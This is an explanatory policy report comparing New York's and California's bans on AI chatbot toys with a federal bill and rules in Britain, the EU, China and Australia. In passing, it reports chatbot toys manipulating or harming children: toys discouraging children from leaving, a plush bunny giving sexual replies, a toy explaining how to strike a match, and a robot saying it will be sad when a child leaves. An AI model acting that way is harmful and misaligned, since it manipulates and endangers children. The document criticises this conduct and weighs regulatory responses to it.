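The table compares New York's ban with California's SB 867. The New York terms come from the final text from the New York State Senate, and the California terms come from descriptions by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and other legislative staff.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
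| In force | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | 22 February 2027 to February 2032 |
| Age of the children a toy is for | Under 16 | 12 or younger |
| Toy | A physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play | A consumer product the manufacturer designed or intended for play |
| Chatbot | Gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship | Designed to remember the user, ask unprompted about emotions and discuss personal matters |
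| Who can sue | People injured by a violation | The attorney general, against operators only |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees | Up to $15,000 per day for each violation |

California's test of what a chatbot is "capable of" is harder to avoid than New York's test of what its maker designed it to do. A toymaker might comply in New York by instructing the model never to bring up feelings first, but in California a toy bear would still be illegal if it could keep up a friendship with a child.

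California exempts stand-alone speakers that take voice commands, as long as they do not sustain a relationship or say things likely to provoke an emotional response. A company could put a plain voice assistant in a bear-shaped case, for playing songs or setting timers, and argue that the exemption applies. That argument would be weaker if the toy also told the child it had missed them.

The two states' penalties could add up to very different totals. If 1,000 California families each bought a banned robot, and a court counted each purchase as a violation and each family as injured, the seller would owe at least $1 million. A court might not count every buyer as injured, though. A parent could argue that paying for an illegal product is itself a loss, while a seller would reply that the robot worked as advertised and hurt nobody.

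California's attorney general may also enforce the ban, though the ban's section on lawsuits mentions only injured people. The state's Justice Department told legislators that it would need a lawyer, an investigator, a technology specialist and a legal secretary to investigate and prosecute violations, costing up to about $850,000 a year. Legislators would have to approve that money separately. The estimate would help a company challenge the ban in court, since it suggests that a state official plans to enforce it.

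A company that sells in both states will usually have to design its toys around California's rules, which cover older children and more kinds of chatbot. A toy that is legal in California will therefore seldom break New York's law, which makes the toy industry's complaint about conflicting state rules less serious, at least for these two states. This will change in January 2031, when California's ban ends and New York's will have almost fourteen months left.

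### Other states

In June Pluribus News mentioned a Maryland bill that would have regulated AI toys rather than banning them. It died in the legislature. Its failure is weak evidence that regulation is harder to pass than a ban, because state bills often die for lack of time.

More states have passed laws on companion chatbots in general. On 1 June The Toy Association listed ten that had enacted laws on them or on similar technology in 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Maine, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington. Republicans control some of these states' legislatures, including those of Idaho and Iowa, and Democrats control others, including those of Oregon and Hawaii. Companies can still sell a toy whose chatbot fits these laws' definitions, but they may have to meet requirements such as the reminders that Oregon and Washington mandate.

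On 3 December, nine days after the New York signing, Common Dreams reported that consumer advocates were urging states to ban AI toys. One said that "we cannot rely on corporations to make decisions" about the safety of toys that children cuddle. Amazon had announced its removals the day before and can reverse that policy at any time, so the advocates were arguing in part that a retailer's policy is no substitute for a law.

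Most state legislatures begin their sessions in January, so 2027 will be the first real test of whether New York has started a trend. The wording of new bills will help show which state they are modeled on. A bill is probably based on New York's if it covers only chatbots that ask unprompted questions about emotions, or if it borrows its definition of a toy from the federal law on phthalates. A reference to a user's "social needs" probably comes from California. The choice matters to toy makers because copying New York would leave more toys on sale than copying California.

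### A national ban in Congress

Congressman Blake Moore's AI Children's Toy Safety Act, introduced on 20 April 2026, goes further than either state's law. His office says it would ban making, importing, selling or distributing "any children's toy or childcare article" with an AI chatbot in it. His announcement includes no end date and no requirement that the chatbot act as a companion. The bill would apparently ban even a talking globe with no memory, which New York probably allows.

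Federal product-safety law defines a "child care article" as a product that helps children aged three or younger sleep, feed or teethe. If Moore's bill uses the term the same way, it would also cover a chatbot in a baby's sleep soother, which might not count as a toy.

The ban on imports is the most important practical difference. Moore's office says more than 1,500 AI toy companies operate in China. Federal customs officers, unlike state officials, inspect cargo arriving from abroad and could stop a container of banned toys at a port. They would have more trouble stopping single toys that overseas sellers mail directly to families.

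Moore's office overstates some of the evidence. It says many of the toys PIRG tested discouraged people from leaving, but PIRG had fully tested only three toys by then, and only two of them ever did.

Moore has little time left to pass the bill, which will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A member would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so they will decide which bills get a hearing in the next Congress. Moore is a Republican, so a new version would have a better chance with a Democratic co-sponsor.

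He should be able to find one. Senators of both parties have pressed toy companies about chatbots, and California's ban passed almost unanimously. A toy ban is also narrow enough for Congress to add to a larger bill on children and technology. The ban would then depend on the rest of that bill, including any provisions on overriding state AI laws, and would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto.

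### Britain's review and the letter to Downing Street

British law already requires every toy to be safe before it goes on sale, including online. Kate Dearden, the minister for consumer protection, said so in a parliamentary answer on 23 December 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Toys and Games* (2025). She acknowledged that toys that break the rules are still available. The product-safety regulator looks for them by monitoring online marketplaces and making test purchases.

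The government had been considering whether AI required new rules. Earlier that month another minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that a review of the toy regulations would look at AI. She said the government would have to consult before deciding on changes (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

On 6 July 2026, the business department and the product-safety regulator asked the public for evidence on toy safety. "Every parent should be able to buy toys for their children with complete confidence", Dearden said, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. Parents, businesses and consumer groups were invited to respond by 6 October, according to Business Companion's *Government steps up action to protect children as AI-enabled toys emerge*. SCL, a British technology-law society, lists questions about chemicals, online marketplaces and the costs of following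 European rules, as well as AI, in *UK government calls for evidence over toy safety reforms*.

The Luocute bunny's sexual replies made the matter more urgent in early November. Mortimer reported that the toy's listing offered conversation in 66 languages and the option to clone a parent's voice. The government told Byline Times that it was "urgently investigating".

On 20 November, four days before Hochul signed New York's law, campaigners delivered a letter from 52 MPs and peers to Downing Street. Baroness Finlay of Llandaff, a doctor who sits in the House of Lords, led the signatories. They asked the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to use his existing powers to stop sales of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys were proved safe, according to Mortimer.

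The letter and Baroness Lloyd's answer of a year earlier seem to conflict over how quickly the government can act, but they may concern different powers. Rewriting the toy regulations requires a consultation. Taking an unsafe product off the market is quicker, and British authorities do it regularly. But they usually remove a particular toy for a particular fault, whereas the letter asked for the whole category to be removed.

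The bunny shows why the signatories wanted that. Amazon removed it and reprinted its children's Christmas catalogue without a page of AI toys, according to campaigners. But the parents' group Set@16 says the bunny was off sale for only about 48 hours. If the group is right, even a ruling against that one toy would need constant checking.

The government said it was "urgently investigating" the bunny, but that statement does not answer the letter's demand. Ministers have not promised a ban or a date for new toy rules.

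The government has moved faster on chatbots outside toys. In June it said it would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play, and make other AI chat apps restrict "intimate functionalities", according to the law firm CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026). These plans may not cover a toy like the bunny, which gave sexual answers but was never mainly meant for sexual role-play. Whether the rule for chat apps would apply depends on whether the government counts a plush toy's chatbot as an app.

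### The European Union, China and Australia

The European Union's new Toy Safety Regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 but will not fully apply until 1 August 2030, according to Business Wales' *Toys safety regulations*. Makers will have to consider risks to children's mental health when they assess a digital toy, as well as dangers such as choking and toxic chemicals. The US product-safety commission takes a narrower view of toy safety that largely leaves out psychological harm.

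The regulation does not explain how to test whether a chatbot toy's conversation is good for a three-year-old. Technical committees usually work out such details later, in standards. They have until the regulation fully applies in 2030, by which time a child who was three when it came into force will be seven.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems, including those in toys, that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A toy that talked a child into something dangerous might break this rule. A robot that says it will be sad when the child leaves is a harder case, because a regulator would have to show that the remark changed the child's behaviour and was likely to do significant harm.

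California's ban ends five months after the EU regulation fully applies, which is too soon to learn much from it. New York's ban expires about eighteen months after the regulation fully applies, so its lawmakers could draw on Europe's experience when deciding whether to renew it. If European inspectors can reliably tell safe chatbot toys from unsafe ones, New York could adopt their tests. If they cannot, supporters of renewing the ban will have a stronger case.

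Under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on Northern Ireland, the EU regulation will apply there but not in England, Scotland or Wales. The UK Government's *Response form* asks whether the rest of the country should take a similar approach, and whether it should keep accepting toys that meet EU requirements. Copying the EU rules would let a company sell the same toy in Belfast and Liverpool. If the government wrote its own rules, it could act on chatbots before 2030, but some toy makers would have to meet two sets of rules.

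China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users. The draft required a guardian's consent before a child could use such a service for emotional companionship, and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. It covered services offered to the public in China, so a Chinese manufacturer could comply at home and still export toys with neither protection. Importing countries therefore cannot rely on Chinese rules to make the toys safe.

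Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required AI companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. Like the laws in Oregon and Washington, the codes are aimed at chatbots in general. They cover the sexual conversations that have shocked testers, but they don't prohibit a toy from explaining how to strike a match.

### How a standard differs from a ban

An official enforcing a ban only has to decide whether a toy is in the banned category, while a safety standard also requires someone to find out how the toy behaves.

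European toy regulation is an example of the second approach. Lawmakers set a general requirement, such as that a toy must not endanger a child's health. Technical committees turn it into tests, such as pulling on a teddy bear's eye with a set force to see whether it comes off. The maker runs these tests, keeps a file of the results and puts a CE mark on the toy to declare that it complies. If no agreed standard covers a risk, an approved outside body has to examine the toy. Inspectors check some toys after they go on sale and can order unsafe ones off the market.

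This system suits chatbot toys badly because the maker can change the language model after the toy has passed. The toy's replies also vary, so a test would have to set an acceptable failure rate. Legislators rarely want to set one, because they would have to say how often a toy may tell a child to do something dangerous, such as jump from a window.

Some researchers who are worried about the toys prefer standards to a ban. A University of Cambridge team found that AI toys misread young children's emotions and struggled with kinds of play that matter for development, according to Beech's *Are toys with artificial intelligence that ‘talk’ to young children safe?*. The team recommended new safety marks on the toys and tighter regulation to protect children's "psychological safety". These findings are closer to Fairplay's concerns than PIRG's tests are, because a toy can misread a sad child without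 saying anything rude or dangerous. The findings could also support a ban if companies cannot make toys that do better.

Many parents would be interested in a mark. BSI (2026), Britain's national standards body, surveyed 1,000 British parents and found that 65% were concerned that AI toys could replace real friendships. Yet more than half would let their children use AI toys or devices unsupervised, and only 46% thought their child could tell AI from a human. BSI also sells product certification, so it stands to gain from a new mark.

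The survey also suggests that parents who already leave children alone with these toys might do so more often if the box carried a safety mark. That would be reasonable if the mark covered the toy's conversation, but a mark that covered only wiring and small parts could mislead them. A label would have to state plainly which it covered.

Neither approach works without enforcement. Britain has required toys to be safe for years, yet campaigners still found chatbot toys on sale there with no evidence of testing. The same little-known sellers could ignore a ban, but they would be easier to catch, because an inspector who sees "AI companion for kids 3+" in a listing has good reason to act without buying and testing the toy. Most of that advantage remains under California's broad definition, but less of it does in New York, where inspectors may have to find out whether the toy remembers a child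 and asks about feelings.

The British letter combines the two approaches by asking for a ban that lasts until the toys are proven safe. New York's and California's bans end on fixed dates, whether or not a safety test exists by then. Companies have more reason to help develop a test if the ban ends only when toys pass one. Under a fixed date they can wait, though they risk a renewal if they have made no progress.
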